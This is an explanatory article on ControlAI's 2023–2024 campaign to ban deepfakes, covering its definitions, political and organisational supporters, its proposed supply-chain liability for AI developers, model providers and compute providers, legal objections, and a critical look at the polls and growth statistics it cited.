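# ControlAI's 2024 campaign to ban deepfakes

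## What was ControlAI's campaign against deepfakes, and who joined it?

ControlAI is a British non-profit that lobbies governments over the dangers of artificial intelligence. From December 2023 to June 2024 it campaigned for a ban on deepfakes, the lifelike false images, videos and voices that almost anyone can now produce with AI tools. It wanted lawmakers to punish the people who create and spread deepfakes, and to hold liable the companies that build the AI models, offer them to the public or rent out the computers that run them.

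Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in October 2023, shortly before the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The group's stated focus is human extinction, and deepfakes are a lesser concern. It argues in *About Us* that nobody knows how to control an AI vastly more powerful than people, so anyone who builds superintelligence (AI more capable than humans across the board) puts the species at risk. The group wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. In its first month, Miotti and a colleague, Akash Wasil, wrote *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on that danger. The paper called for a multinational consortium to oversee the most advanced AI and a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train it. Miotti also listed an affiliation with Conjecture, a London AI company, on the paper.

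ControlAI ran two short campaigns before the one on deepfakes. Around the summit, it opposed "responsible scaling policies", the AI companies' own rules for when they may build more powerful models. In November and December 2023, it fought a French-led attempt to keep binding rules for foundation models (the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT) out of the European Union's AI Act. ControlAI claims to have won both, in *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* and *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*. It was not the only group campaigning on the AI Act, though. *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) reported on a ControlAI poll and an open letter arranged by another organisation.

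### What counted as a deepfake

ControlAI defined deepfakes more narrowly than everyday speech, in which the word means more or less any convincing AI fake. Its policy statement *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain*, published on 31 January 2024, applies the word to a voice, image or video that someone has generated with AI, without the subject's consent, and that "a reasonable person would mistake as real". It excludes "innocuous" manipulation, such as satire, memes and parody.

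Each part of that wording exempts something. Because consent matters, actors can still license their digital likenesses, as ControlAI noted on its campaign page. A crude cartoon is not covered because nobody would take it for real, and neither is a forgery made by hand in an ordinary photo editor, because no AI produced it. The exclusion for satire is harder to apply. A realistic clip of a politician confessing to something absurd might be meant as a joke but deceive many of the people who see it, and the statement gives no test for deciding whether it counts as satire. In *Combatting deepfakes*, the longer policy paper that followed in February, Miotti and Wasil (2024) looked to American law for a test. They cited the exceptions that courts already make for parody in copyright and defamation cases. They also cited the NO AI FRAUD Act, a bill then before Congress that would have judges weigh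 the harm against factors such as whether the fake transforms its material or comments on a matter of public concern.

ControlAI also used a second, slightly different definition. The text it asked politicians to sign defined deepfakes as AI-generated voices, images or videos of real people, again made without consent, that someone creates to produce sexual imagery, commit fraud or undermine democracy. This definition replaces the reasonable-person test with the maker's purpose. Read literally, the January wording might not cover a fake pornographic video that opens with a notice saying AI made it, since a viewer who has read the notice is not fooled. The purpose-based wording does cover it. Miotti and Wasil certainly meant to include such videos, because they argue against relying on labels on the ground that a woman in one suffers whether or not viewers know it is fake.

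### From December 2023 to June 2024

ControlAI dates the campaign from December 2023, the month EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, but the idea is slightly older. The group's list of its press coverage includes a headline from 24 October 2023 about voters wanting a ban on deepfakes. Miotti argued for the campaign on the British channel Talk TV on 11 January 2024 and in the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* on 4 February.

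Two deepfake incidents in January 2024 helped the campaign. Voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. A few days later, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread so widely that X temporarily blocked searches for her name (Future of Life Institute, *The Year of Fake*, 2024). ControlAI released its policy statement at the end of January.

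The campaign was busiest in February. Miotti and Wasil published their paper, and ControlAI had draft bills ready for the British and American legislatures. A group of British politicians announced their support mid-month. An open letter on deepfakes appeared on 21 February, and an international coalition of organisations launched that week.

The campaign then reached Scotland. On 27 February the political magazine *Holyrood* published an article sponsored by ControlAI, *Deepfakes are a growing threat to our democracy and our privacy*. In it Toura (2024), then a policy analyst at the group, argued that regulating a small number of AI companies and cloud providers would work better than chasing millions of users. Two days later Kevin Stewart, a Scottish National Party (SNP) member of the Scottish Parliament, lodged a motion titled "ControlAI Campaign".

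Stewart (2024), in *ControlAI Campaign*, asked the Parliament to express concern about sexual deepfakes of adults and children, about identity theft that was "industrialising fraud", and about the disruption of elections. The motion then "supports the goals of the ControlAI campaign" and urges ministers in London to think about legislating for tighter controls. Those include making it a crime to create or spread deepfakes, and making "model developers and computer and service providers" liable for negligence, that is, for harm that follows when they fail to take reasonable care. This is ControlAI's own programme almost item for item. ("Computer" is probably a slip for "compute", the industry's word for computing power.)

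Eighteen other members of the 129-seat parliament added their names. The official page shows nineteen entries, but John Mason appears twice. Fourteen of the eighteen sat for Stewart's party, two for Labour and two for the Greens.

The Scottish Parliament's *About votes and motions* describes a motion as a short statement that most often serves to raise awareness of an issue or to recognise a group, business or individual. Members have six weeks to support it. If members of more than one party support it, the Parliamentary Bureau, a committee, may pick it for a debate, though many motions never get that far. This kind of motion doesn't change any law, and Stewart's could only ask another government to consider changing one. The Parliament's website now gives its status as "Fallen", so it lapsed without the Parliament agreeing to it. ControlAI accurately counts among its achievements a motion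 in the Scottish Parliament that supported it by name, but the endorsement came from nineteen members, including Stewart, and not from the Parliament as a whole.

There is less record of the campaign after that. The press list has an item from April, when the British government announced a new offence of creating sexual deepfakes, but by May the coverage was about other AI dangers. An older version of ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* gave the campaign's dates as December 2023 to "Present". ControlAI later changed the end date to June 2024 but left the list of achievements unchanged, so it claimed no new ones for the last part of the campaign.

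### The legislators

Three groups of supporters came forward in February 2024. They are easy to confuse, partly because some people and organisations belong to more than one. The politicians are the group most clearly linked to ControlAI, which counts 64 of them from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists 63 names, one short of the total, from across the political spectrum. The Conservatives include Caroline Nokes, Sir Robert Buckland, Miriam Cates, Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge and Danny Kruger, who is on the party's right. The Labour signatories include Jess Phillips, Harriet Harman, and John McDonnell and Richard Burgon from the party's left. Wendy Chamberlain and Lord Clement-Jones are Liberal Democrats, Alison Thewliss sat for the SNP, and Ben Lake sat for Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. The signatories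 from Northern Ireland include Matthew O'Toole of the nationalist SDLP, Paula Bradshaw of the cross-community Alliance Party, and Baroness Foster, a former leader of the Democratic Unionists. Three members of the Welsh Senedd and Kevin Stewart also signed.

The short statement they signed says that most AI-generated media is harmless or useful, but that deepfakes must be banned. It says that current law slows the sharing of nonconsensual sexual images, but that legal liability must cover production as well as dissemination. It ends by calling for everyone who produces deepfake technology, creates or enables the content, or helps it spread to be held accountable.

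The signatories accepted the central principle that responsibility should extend beyond the person who makes the fake. They did not endorse the particular duties ControlAI wanted to place on companies, because the statement contains none. It doesn't mention negligence, monitoring customers or firms that rent out computing power. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* says the 64 "publicly endorse and support our policy", which is a generous reading of a few sentences. Below the statement, on the same page, ControlAI separately asks any willing MP to propose its draft amendment to an existing bill or to sponsor its full draft as a Private Member's Bill, which a member without a government post can introduce. These were much bigger requests, and signing the statement committed nobody to either.

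### The Campaign to Ban Deepfakes

The coalition of organisations had its own name and website, bandeepfakes.org. Its members included SAG-AFTRA, the American union of screen actors and broadcasters; the women's rights groups National Organization for Women and Equality Now; the children's charity Plan International; Women Against Violence Europe; and Encode Justice, a student movement concerned with AI. The actor Ashley Judd and the psychologist Steven Pinker endorsed it.

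ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute each claim the leading role in the campaign. ControlAI writes that it "spearheaded" the coalition, and that the members are "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere" and back ControlAI's policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* says "we launched a public campaign" and puts ControlAI first in a list of supporters. The institute is an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology and is best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development.

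The institute's own account from the time is vaguer than either claim. *FLI x The Elders, and #BanDeepfakes*, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter for February 2024, says that a coalition "has formed" and names both the institute and ControlAI as members, but does not name a founder. Outside coverage tends to favour the institute. In *Bans on deepfakes take us only so far*, an *MIT Technology Review* newsletter, Heikkilä (2024) reported the launch and mentioned the Future of Life Institute, SAG-AFTRA and Encode Justice, but not ControlAI. Heikkilä may simply have chosen the better-known names.

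The two groups' web pages share a definition of deepfakes, a pair of statistics, and a sentence to the effect that only a ban at every stage of production and distribution will work. ControlAI had published the statistics and the argument on 31 January, about three weeks before the coalition appeared, which fits its claim that the members were backing its policies. But the institute was making much the same case in its January newsletter, where it called for a ban on creating and spreading deepfakes and for liability for the software's developers and deployers. The two groups were evidently working from the same plan by then, though it is unclear who drew it up.

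The Future of Life Institute was still campaigning in August 2024, two months after ControlAI's campaign had ended, when it announced in a press release that the singer Annie Lennox and the Artist Rights Alliance had joined. *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign* (Cumming, 2024) lists the institute among the members, does not mention ControlAI, and gives an institute employee as the press contact. The campaign was most likely a joint venture in which ControlAI strongly influenced the policy and the institute ran the public campaign and kept it going, though no document settles who recruited whom. ControlAI is right that most members came from outside the field of AI risk, but both organisations that claim to have led them belong to that field.

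### The open letter

ControlAI's January policy statement and a later open letter are both titled "Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain", so a search for one will also find the other. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised the letter three weeks after the statement and was its lead author.

The letter, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), appeared on 21 February on OpenLetter.net, a site that Jaan Tallinn funds. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed the letter. It makes three demands of lawmakers:

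- They should fully criminalise deepfake child pornography, even where the children in it are fictional.
- They should set criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly creates harmful deepfakes or knowingly helps them spread.
- They should require software developers and distributors to prevent their products from creating harmful deepfakes, and hold them liable if their safeguards are too easy to get around.

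Critch's text is close to ControlAI's programme, but it does not single out companies that rent out computing power. Its definition of a deepfake is broader in one respect, covering "grossly misleading" fakes as well as non-consensual ones, and it protects satire only when people can easily recognise it as synthetic. It is also milder in tone towards business, and suggests that well-designed laws need not be "excessively burdensome". After the demands, it lists reasons and warns that not every signer will agree with all of them.

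The signatories were much better known than the organisations behind the letter. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook; Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League; the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen; the former American presidential candidate Andrew Yang; and Steven Pinker. Insurance Journal also noted two former presidents of Estonia, researchers at Google DeepMind and one from OpenAI. The proposed laws would bind both companies.

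Reported signature counts differ because people were still signing as journalists wrote. OpenLetter.net announced the letter on 21 February in PR Newswire's *More than 300 international experts release open letter* (2024). Insurance Journal reported over 400 signatures that same morning, and Silicon UK's *Open Letter Urges AI Deepfake Regulation* reported over 440. Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024) reported more than 850, and a later copy of the letter's page shows 1,655. The site displays signatures immediately and relies on other signers to check them afterwards, so these totals can include names that nobody has yet reviewed.

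ControlAI's documented part in the letter is small. The announcement's acknowledgements first list three bodies that helped prepare or promote it: OpenLetter.net, the Center for AI Safety and a lab called Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory. They then list ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI among groups linked to bandeepfakes.org that promoted the letter by email. *Over 300 global experts urge governments to tackle deepfake threats* (Brady, 2024) does not include ControlAI among the collaborating organisations, and ControlAI does not include the letter in its own list of achievements.

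ControlAI may have influenced the text more than that. Apart from the title, Critch's letter shares two phrases with ControlAI's statement of 31 January: governments must "impose obligations throughout the supply chain", and AI progress makes deepfakes "fast, cheap, and easy". Either Critch borrowed from ControlAI or both worked from a common draft. But nobody has credited ControlAI with writing any of the letter, and the people who signed it were endorsing Critch's three demands, not ControlAI's campaign.

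## What would the ban have required of users and companies?

The politicians who signed ControlAI's statement backed a principle. *Combatting deepfakes*, by Miotti and Wasil, proposes in detail what the law should require of each person and company that helps make a deepfake possible.

They describe a supply chain with four links. A model developer trains the model. A model provider, often the same company as the developer, gives people access to it through an online service or as a download. A compute provider rents out the computing power needed to train or run the model. The creator then uses the model to make the fake. In early 2024, only a handful of groups, such as OpenAI, Google, Stability AI and Midjourney, could build a powerful image generator, and a few large firms supplied most of the computing power for work on that scale. But billions of people could make a deepfake with no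 knowledge of AI, sometimes in under thirty seconds.

### Why punish more than the creator

The case against punishing creators alone is mostly practical, because somebody has to notice the fake and the police then have to find whoever made it. Miotti and Wasil cite a New Jersey high school where, in October 2023, more than 30 girls learned that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them. Reports suggested that the girls did not know which boys were responsible or whether the images still existed. In January 2024, more than 100 deepfakes of Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, promoted an investment scam online. The group behind them had been caught in a similar scam months earlier, and Miotti and Wasil knew of no legal action against it. Even a prompt response can come too late. Toura noted that the sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift drew more than 47 million views before their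 removal.

Legal scholars Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) have since reached the same view of creators. In *Deepfake Liability*, they call suing creators an exercise in futility, because many are anonymous, some are abroad, and the teenagers among them have no money to pay damages. The New Jersey case can't show that punishing creators fails, though, because the state had no law against creating or sharing deepfakes at the time and nobody there had tried it.

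### The duties at each link

Making or spreading a deepfake would be a crime, and anyone harmed by one could sue its creators and distributors for damages. Miotti and Wasil do not suggest sentences or discuss what the accused would need to have known. The question of knowledge matters especially for distributors, since people often share a convincing fake because they believe it.

On 27 February 2024, Lord Clement-Jones, one of the campaign's signatories, put down two amendments to the UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*. They give an idea of how such offences might work. Under one, a prosecutor would have to prove that someone intentionally made a sexual deepfake. If the person shown was an adult, the maker could escape conviction by showing that the adult had consented. The other covered fraud, and required proof that the maker knew, suspected or had reasonable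 grounds to suspect that the deepfake was likely to be used for fraud. The maximum sentences were ten years and five years respectively. Both amendments covered making deepfakes but not sharing them, and neither put any duty on developers.

For companies, Miotti and Wasil chose a negligence standard. In an ordinary negligence claim, the person suing has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused them harm. A company that took reasonable care is not liable, even if harm occurred. But they also write that companies "must show" they have applied suitable techniques, which seems to shift the burden of proof to the company. This would be a considerable change in favour of victims, and they don't discuss it.

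Developers would have three duties. They would have to stop their models producing sexual deepfakes and fraudulent content, by removing the ability or training the models to refuse. They would have to show that users could not easily get round these safeguards. They would also have to keep illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse, out of their training data. For this last duty, Miotti and Wasil first ask for a guarantee but then set a weaker standard, saying that developers should be liable unless they use "reasonable techniques". A developer that searched carefully but missed one illegal image would break the guarantee without being negligent.

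Model providers and compute providers would both have to monitor how customers use their services, detect those trying to make deepfakes and cut them off. Possible measures include verified accounts and access through an application programming interface (API), which keeps the model on the provider's own servers and lets the provider cut off access. These duties suit model providers better because a company that runs an image generator can see every request. A firm that rents out processors usually knows who its customers are and how much computing they buy, but not what images their software is making.

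Miotti and Wasil offer a precedent for each kind of duty. For developers, they cite GPS chips, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in weapons. This shows that governments can require a limit inside a general-purpose product. But a model can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it has consented, whereas a GPS chip can measure its own speed.

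The duties on providers are more like those on banks, which must verify their customers' identities, assess the risk of money laundering, monitor transactions and report crimes. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had told Congress that similar checks could help prevent the misuse of AI.

The precedent for training data is LAION-5B, a large image collection that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and many other models. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained child sexual abuse material, and the organisation behind it withdrew it. No law required the withdrawal, and Miotti and Wasil mention it because they wanted to make such action compulsory. They make the same argument about a model-sharing site that lost its supply of computing power over child sexual material. They name Amazon as the supplier, but the headline of the article they cite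 names OctoML as the company that ended the partnership.

ControlAI had asked for less in the statement it published on 31 January. The statement put the same three duties on developers, but the only other companies it mentioned were "AI deployers", which provide or facilitate access to AI systems. They would have to make reasonable efforts to prevent the creation and distribution of deepfakes. The statement did not mention compute providers or use the word negligence. On the campaign's policy page, ControlAI went further than the paper in one respect, by adding "service providers", which it did not define, and calling for everyone involved in creating deepfakes to answer for the damage they cause. Taken literally, that would make companies liable even if they had been careful.

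### The New Hampshire robocall

Miotti and Wasil use the fake Biden calls to New Hampshire voters to show what their law would change. Under existing law, they write, the authorities might pursue the creator for election fraud, but the companies whose services made the fake possible would not have to change anything. Miotti and Wasil overlooked the rules on phone calls. Romero-Moreno records in *Deepfake detection in generative AI* that the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, later proposed a $6 million fine for illegal robocalls.

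To convict the creator under the ban, a prosecutor would have to prove that the accused had made the recording with AI, that Biden had not consented, and that a reasonable person would have believed the voice was his. Whoever placed the calls would be liable for spreading the fake. The phone company that carried them is not one of the four links, though it might count as a "service provider".

The company that offered the voice-cloning tool would be the next target. Miotti and Wasil write that if a provider had failed to monitor its users or verify their identities, it would be sued and "face appropriate penalties". A court would presumably ask whether the provider had asked for evidence that the speaker had agreed, whether it could have noticed that a customer was cloning the president's voice, and whether it could identify the account afterwards. If a different company had developed the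 model, the court would ask whether that company had built in safeguards against such cloning and how easily a user could get round them. A compute provider would be much harder to blame. Its customer was probably the voice company, not the caller, so reasonable care might only mean checking that the voice company had its own safeguards.

This would matter only if someone could establish which model had produced the recording. In *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, Lui and Miglionico call it an "onerous" burden for victims to prove which step in an AI supply chain led to the harm. Reversing the burden of proof would not help, because a victim has to identify the company before it can be asked to show that it was careful.

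It is also unclear who could sue. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues think political deepfakes are a poor fit for this kind of claim, since no particular person suffers "harm to democracy", and they expect courts would not recognise a duty of care. Biden could object to the use of his voice, and a voter who stayed at home might have a complaint, but either injury is hard to value in money. A law could avoid the problem by letting a regulator fine the company. Miotti and Wasil mention penalties but no regulator. Negligence would work much better for the New Jersey schoolgirls, who are identifiable people with serious injuries.

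### Free speech, existing law and watermarks

Miotti and Wasil answer the objection that a ban would violate the First Amendment by pointing out that American law already limits some kinds of speech, including defamation. They cite *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court held that a public official suing for defamation must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The case shows that courts can balance free speech against protection from defamation. But recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so if courts applied the same rule to political deepfakes, a company that had merely been careless might escape liability. It is uncertain whether courts would apply the rule to the maker of a tool.

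Critics have raised the same objection to the bills the paper draws on. In *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, the American free-speech group FIRE imagines a teacher facing thousands of dollars in damages for showing a class an AI-generated video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy, because the video looks too real. The paper takes its test for free-speech exceptions from the NO AI FRAUD Act. Valases argues on a George Washington University blog that this act is so broad that an ordinary computer might count as a "personal cloning service" and cost its maker $50,000 for each one sold.

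Miotti and Wasil's argument that existing law fell short was stronger in early 2024 than it is now, because legislatures have since passed new laws. At the time, no US federal law dealt specifically with deepfakes. Britain's Online Safety Act required social media companies to remove illegal content or face fines of up to 10% of global revenue, but this duty applied only after someone had posted the content. Another British bill would have covered people who made equipment for creating intimate images, but only if they intended that use. Miotti and Wasil objected that a toolmaker could claim to have had consensual images in mind.

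This is the paper's best argument for using negligence. A court would ask what the company did about foreseeable misuse, and would not have to discover what it privately intended. Criminal law in other countries has a similar limitation. According to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), liability under German law depends mainly on whether someone acted deliberately, and it falls on individuals because companies cannot commit crimes. The distinction between purpose-built and general-purpose models also came up in amendments to the UK's *Crime and Policing Bill*.

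Watermarking means hiding a signal in AI-generated material so that software can recognise it later. Miotti and Wasil reject it as a substitute for their ban, partly because researchers at Harvard had shown in 2023 that a determined adversary could remove such marks. That is a good reason not to rely on watermarks alone, though most schoolboys are not that determined. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues want watermarks that identify the creator as well as the software, and expect the prospect of being traced to deter many people. Synthesia, an AI video company, adopted a similar system after people used its service for misinformation. It marks its videos with where and how they were made, and keeps a record of every one.

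### Sexual fakes with a label

The paper's other objection to watermarks is that a label does not undo the harm of a sexual fake. This is surely right, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition that depends on viewers being fooled. ControlAI was aware of the problem, and its policy page included the question of whether people could get round the ban by labelling their fakes.

One solution would be to judge the image without its label. Anyone can crop the label out, so later viewers may never see it, and a developer deciding what its model should refuse can't know what captions people will add. But the teacher's Reagan video would then be a deepfake too, even if every child in the room knows how it was made.

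Legislators could instead deal with labels explicitly. Under the 2023 draft of the NO FAKES Act, a disclaimer would be no defence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Recommended Amendments to Legislative Proposals on Deepfakes* (2024). Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *Deepfakes Are Hard to Punish* instead proposed a federal crime that would not apply if the fake carried a disclaimer. That exemption might be adequate for fraud and elections, where the damage comes from deception. The wrong in a sexual deepfake is the lack of consent, so a law would do better to make it a separate offence that applies whether or not anyone was fooled. Clement-Jones's amendments separated sexual fakes from fraud, though they did not define "deepfake".

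### What counts as reasonable care

Miotti and Wasil list steps a company might take but don't explain how a court should decide whether it had done enough. A filter that stops most attempts will still let some through, and the paper sets no acceptable failure rate.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues are more specific, at least about sexual images. They would apply American product liability law, under which a product has a defective design if it lacks cost-effective safety measures. In their view, a safe image generator would make the creators of sexual deepfakes traceable and prevent the use of identifiable people. It might, for example, produce sexual images only from written descriptions and not allow photo uploads. A company that met these standards would not be liable if its model still produced a harmful fake. A company whose model produced only low-risk images, such as pictures of armchairs,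 would need fewer safeguards.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues present the liability of AI manufacturers as an idea new to the literature, although ControlAI had published a version of it two years earlier. The main difference is that ControlAI wanted new legislation, while they want courts to extend existing law, which may be quicker. But American courts have not settled whether software is a product, though a federal court in Florida treated an AI companion app as one in 2025. Courts may also hesitate to award compensation where nobody was physically injured. A company can also argue that the user caused the harm, to which Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues answer that someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground can be liable even if another person fires it.

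Lui and Miglionico, who write about financial scams, would divide liability among the creators of deepfakes, software developers and social media platforms. Developers would be liable in negligence if they failed to take due care over the safety of their software, and would need a licence before releasing it. But Lui and Miglionico concede that it would be hard to work out each party's share, and that sharing liability might weaken accountability while overburdening AI providers. ControlAI's four links could also weaken accountability, since each company could blame the next.

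A single standard for all deepfakes may also be the wrong approach. *The NO FAKES Act is a Necessary First Step to Uniform Protection* recommends narrowing that bill's exemptions for developers specifically for sexually explicit deepfakes, whereas ControlAI asked companies to take reasonable steps against sexual imagery, fraud and political fakes alike. Companies can fairly easily refuse requests for pornography featuring real people. But a fraudulent video may show only a man in a suit talking about investments, and the company cannot tell from the video whether he agreed to appear. A cautious company might refuse to depict any recognisable person without proof of consent, which would block much of the satire that ControlAI wanted to keep legal.

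### Models that people can download

All the duties to monitor users depend on a company being able to see what they are doing, and Miotti and Wasil explain why it often can't. A provider that keeps a model on its own servers can log requests, limit them, fix a safety problem or close an account. Once people have downloaded a model, the provider can do none of this, which is why downloadable tools appeal to people who want to make deepfakes.

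The ban could do little about copies of deepfake software already in circulation. Prosecutors could still charge the creators, websites might have to stop offering the files, and cloud companies could refuse to run them, but a copy on a home computer would keep working. Miotti and Wasil acknowledge in the paper that nobody can withdraw downloaded software. Yet in their robocall example they predict that malicious users "would only be able to access deepfake technology through APIs", which could not have come true for years, if ever.

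The proposal comes close to banning downloads of new models, although it doesn't do so explicitly. It lists API access only as a measure that a provider's duty "could include", so a developer might hope to comply in another way, perhaps by removing a model's ability to depict real people before releasing it. The other duties would make that very difficult. A provider can't monitor or cut off people who run the model on their own machines. A developer would also have to show that its safeguards were not easy to circumvent, but users with their own copy can retrain it, and Lui and Miglionico warn that such modifications may make safety measures ineffective and that the people responsible can hide their identity. A company that took legal advice would probably not release for download any general-purpose model that can produce realistic faces or voices.

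That would be a serious loss for the many people who use downloadable models for harmless purposes, and who may have good reasons for not wanting a company to log their work. Preventing sexual abuse might still justify it. Not all scholars see open release as the danger. Lui and Miglionico list open-sourcing, stress tests and access for outside auditors among the precautions a developer could take. Miotti and Wasil answer objections about free speech, watermarking and existing law, but not this one about downloadable models. If Parliament or Congress had adopted their wording unchanged, the future of those models would have depended on how judges interpreted "reasonable".

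## Was the public case sound, and was the ban a step toward wider AI regulation?

ControlAI made its public case mostly with opinion polls and alarming statistics, and left the details of negligence law to its policy paper. The polls are good evidence that people wanted deepfakes banned, but much weaker evidence that they wanted the rest of the programme. The statistics also have problems.

### The YouGov polls

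ControlAI commissioned two online surveys from the polling company YouGov in the autumn of 2023, one in the UK and one in continental Europe. The figures below come from ControlAI's *Poll Results*.

| Country | Fieldwork in 2023 | Adults surveyed | For a ban | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 18–19 October | 2,086 | 86% | 5% |
| France | 21–28 November | 1,095 | 77% | 10% |
| Italy | 21–28 November | 1,052 | 74% | 12% |
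| Spain | 21–28 November | 1,110 | 82% | 11% |
| Germany | 21–28 November | 1,136 | no figure | no figure |

ControlAI does not explain why the German result is missing. The result may have been disappointing, or ControlAI may have left it out by mistake, since it also left Germany out of the list of countries at the top of the page.

In the other four countries the majorities are so large that small flaws in the survey would hardly matter. What people thought they were agreeing to matters more. ControlAI says the question was about banning non-consensual deepfakes, both in its account of this survey and in its *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), but doesn't quote the wording in either. A "ban" could mean anything from prosecuting a man who makes fake pornography of a colleague to shutting down an image generator.

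Neither article reports a poll question about whether developers, model providers or compute providers should be held responsible for deepfakes. The closest question was more general, and 79% of the British sample said tech companies should be liable for harms caused by their technology. That is encouraging for ControlAI, but people could easily agree without considering whether a careless company should pay for what its customer did. After presenting the poll results, ControlAI nevertheless concludes that governments must regulate the technology itself and not only the people who use it.

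### What other pollsters asked

Other polls confirm that the public strongly dislikes sexual deepfakes, and some come closer to testing what ControlAI proposed. In February 2024 the charity CARE paid for a survey of 1,203 British adults by Whitestone Insight (2024), in which 69% strongly agreed and 10% somewhat agreed with a government ban on AI services that produce fake sexual content. The question, as worded in CARE's *Porn 'nudification' ban mooted by Labour is backed by most Brits* (2024), gave "undressing women and children" as its example. Few people are likely to defend an app after hearing that description.

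Two later YouGov questions make a more useful comparison. For *Would you support or oppose making it a criminal offence to create...* (2025), YouGov asked 5,093 British adults about sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent. If YouGov listed the answers in its usual order, from strong support to "don't know", 83% supported making this an offence and 7% opposed it.

A year later, YouGov's *Would you support or oppose making it illegal for AI companies to...* (2026) asked 5,357 adults about companies that supply "tools designed to create intimate images of people without their consent". Opposition more than doubled to 17% when the question was about companies, though 75% still supported the law. The year between the polls may explain some of the difference. Even this question covered only tools designed for abuse, whereas ControlAI also wanted duties on the makers of general-purpose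 models.

The Future of Life Institute's *Ara and Annie Lennox speak out on deepfakes* reports that 75% of Americans favour holding AI developers liable when people use their image models for harm, but it does not name the pollster. American support for some kind of action is well documented. The Program for Public Consultation, at the University of Maryland, surveyed 3,610 registered voters in early 2024 and found that large majorities in both parties supported seven proposals on deepfakes and automated decisions. In Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered "deepfakes" on social media, survey finds* (2025), 84% agreed that people should be protected against unauthorised use of their voice and likeness.

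ControlAI chose a worse figure than any of these. On its policy page, it writes that 77% of the American public "support the regulation of deepfake technology", directly after the results of what it calls a recent poll. The number matches a Pew Research Center survey from February and March 2019, almost five years before the campaign began. Pew asked people to choose between restricting altered videos and images "intended to mislead" and protecting the freedom to publish and access them. Respondents chose restrictions by 77% to 22%. The question covered fakes edited by hand, which ControlAI's own definition leaves out, and Pew did not ask about regulating the technology.

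### Where the growth figures came from

In its statement of 31 January 2024, ControlAI wrote that deepfake sexual content had increased by over 400% and deepfake fraud by 3,000% between 2022 and 2023. Miotti and Wasil repeat both figures in their paper and name the commercial sources, Home Security Heroes and Onfido.

Home Security Heroes, also called Security Hero, is a website about protecting people from online identity fraud. Euronews (2023) reported that the site's analysts had studied 95,820 deepfake videos, 85 online channels and more than 100 websites. In 2026 FactCheckNI examined the site's report because members of the Northern Ireland Assembly had quoted it. FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI* lists among the report's key findings that 98% of deepfake videos were pornographic and that the total number had risen by 550% since 2019. The 2019 total, 14,678, came from a different company,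 Sensity, which sells deepfake detection. Both companies searched for deepfake forums and websites and also looked through popular pornography sites, which may have inflated pornography's share of the videos they found.

FactCheckNI does not list the 400% figure among the findings, and it is hard to reconcile with those it does list. A rise of 550% over four years averages about 60% a year. If the total had risen by 400% in the last year alone, there would have been only about 19,000 videos in 2022, not many more than in 2019. The 400% figure more likely compares the number of new videos made in each year, not the amount of sexual content in existence. ControlAI did not say which it meant.

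Another count found much slower growth. *Exponential Deepfake Porn is Out of Control And a Huge Security Risk* (Sjouwerman, 2023) relays research reported by *WIRED* that found 113,000 new videos on popular deepfake pornography sites in the first nine months of 2023, an increase of 54%. Home Security Heroes' total for all deepfake videos online was smaller than that, so it was probably far too low.

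The problem was large. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), an academic study, counted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos on one site in November 2023. They depicted 3,800 people, and viewers had watched them more than 1.5 billion times. ControlAI could have used numbers like these, which are shocking even without a growth rate.

The 3,000% figure has a narrower meaning than ControlAI gave it. Onfido sells identity checks, the kind in which a bank asks a new customer to photograph a passport and film their own face. Onfido (2023) announced a 31-fold increase in deepfakes, or 3,000%, in a press release that also launched its "Fraud Lab". Which?'s *Scam alert* explains that the figure is the increase in attempts to commit identity fraud with deepfakes from 2022 to 2023. The data for the following year's edition came from checks that Onfido itself had processed, according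 to Entrust's *Deepfake Attacks Strike Every Five Minutes*, published after Entrust bought Onfido.

So the figure covers attempts that one company detected, whether or not they would have succeeded. It leaves out most of what people think of as deepfake fraud, such as the fake Rishi Sunak investment videos or a phone call in a daughter's cloned voice. Better detection would also raise the figure, even if criminals' behaviour didn't change.

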